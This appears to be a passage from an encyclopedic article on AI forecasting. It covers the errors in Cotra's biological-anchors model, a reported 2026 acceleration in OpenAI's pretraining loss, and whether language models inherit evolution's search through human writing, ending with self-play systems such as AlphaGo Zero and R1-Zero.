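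Alexander relied on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, which compared newer data from Epoch AI with the forecasts of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had built on her model. Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold annual growth in effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the training method uses it. The newer data put the growth at 10.7-fold a year, which over five years compounds to a factor of 140,000 instead of 600. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three quarters of the underestimate, and faster growth than expected in the amount of computation accounts for the rest.

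Cotra had based her figure for efficiency mainly on a study of image recognition. In 2012 a network called AlexNet had set a new standard for classifying pictures, and by 2019 researchers could match it with 44 times less computation, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra used a lower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on general intelligence. However, later research found that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on the other three main parts.

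When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The biological anchors mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, would barely have changed the forecast. The record therefore says little about whether 10^41 FLOP was a good estimate of evolution's work. (The review itself gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is not Cotra's figure.)

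Her largest error was about the pace of engineering search, and it made her too cautious. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make her calculations irrelevant, but Alexander found that this had not happened as of 2026 and that AI had progressed mainly by scaling up the existing approach. Yudkowsky was still right that her dates were too late.

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

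overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. A modest improvement in prediction accompanied a very large improvement in what the models could do.

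In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commentator on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the apparent speed-up than engineers finding better methods seven times as fast. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could quickly apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power. Spread over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and the Navier–Stokes result, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 comes to about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times it.

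Another worry, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that the graph does not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

Pretraining loss is a poor guide to the overall pace of search because it leaves out progress made in later stages of training. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

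METR's finding about Anthropic is better evidence that the search itself has sped up. Cotra estimated how much more work researchers must be getting done for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computation. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
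3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve times. The second step assumes that labour can partly replace computing power, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the true value is close to zero, no amount of extra labour could have doubled progress without more experiments.

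### Less search, or inherited results

Moravec would have explained the gap of 11 to 14 orders of magnitude by saying that engineers need far less search than evolution did, because they choose their goals, copy what works and use gradients. On this reading, the AI systems of 2026 confirm premise 3 by an enormous margin.

On a second reading, the models inherited the results of evolution's search by learning from text that evolved minds had written, which already contained arithmetic, proofs, programs and plans. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each brain ran at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, together they performed roughly 10^35 FLOP, or 200 million times as much as Grok 4's training run. Most of that thinking left no written trace, but people kept and passed on many of its most useful results. The compute used in a training run includes neither this thinking nor the anchor's 10^41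 FLOP for the evolution that produced those brains.

The two readings predict different results when engineers change the text. Patel and Han took the best public training recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 text came only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, collections covered far more of the internet, and some used a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

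This fits the second reading, since the larger gain came from making better use of what people had written. But choosing the text is engineering too, and engineers found good filters by testing them. Patel and Han caution that their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP. Large models may gain less from carefully selected text, and the main value of better designs may be that they make very large training runs possible.

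Human writing also leaves out some of what evolution found. It records what brains produce, but not how they are wired or how they learn. Evolution gave children a way to learn from little evidence, while engineers had to find their own method, which needs more than a million times as many words. Children also depend on other people's knowledge, since nobody who grew up without language or teaching would prove theorems about fluids, but they need far less of it than machines do.

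Moravec could reply that using human writing is legitimate, because he had always meant engineers to use biology's solutions. That defends his conclusion that AI is feasible, but it also means that the 14 orders of magnitude do not measure how much better engineers search than evolution did, because an unknown part of the difference comes from those solutions.

### Learning without human examples

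Withholding human examples is the most direct way to find out how large that part is. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game go from the rules alone. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

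For these games the first reading is clearly right. People had studied go for more than two thousand years, and the program played better without learning from their games. However, go has exact rules that take very little computation to simulate, and every game ends with a winner. Engineers have no comparable simulator of the world or score for general intelligence.

In 2021 DeepMind tried a broader range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. Its agents learned from scratch by playing hundreds of thousands of different games, and could then handle some they had never seen, such as hide and seek. This is closer to what a rerun of evolution would need, because the agents had to find strategies that worked in many situations. But they did not learn to speak, write programs or do mathematics. AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs, had produced nothing more advanced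 than small neural networks.

R1-Zero, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, falls between these systems and ordinary language models. DeepSeek took a model pretrained on text and trained it further with reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions. The model received a reward when its final answer was correct and followed the required format. Its success rate on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to check and revise its own reasoning during training. Trial and error produced most of that score, but the model had already learned from human text how to solve about one problem in six.
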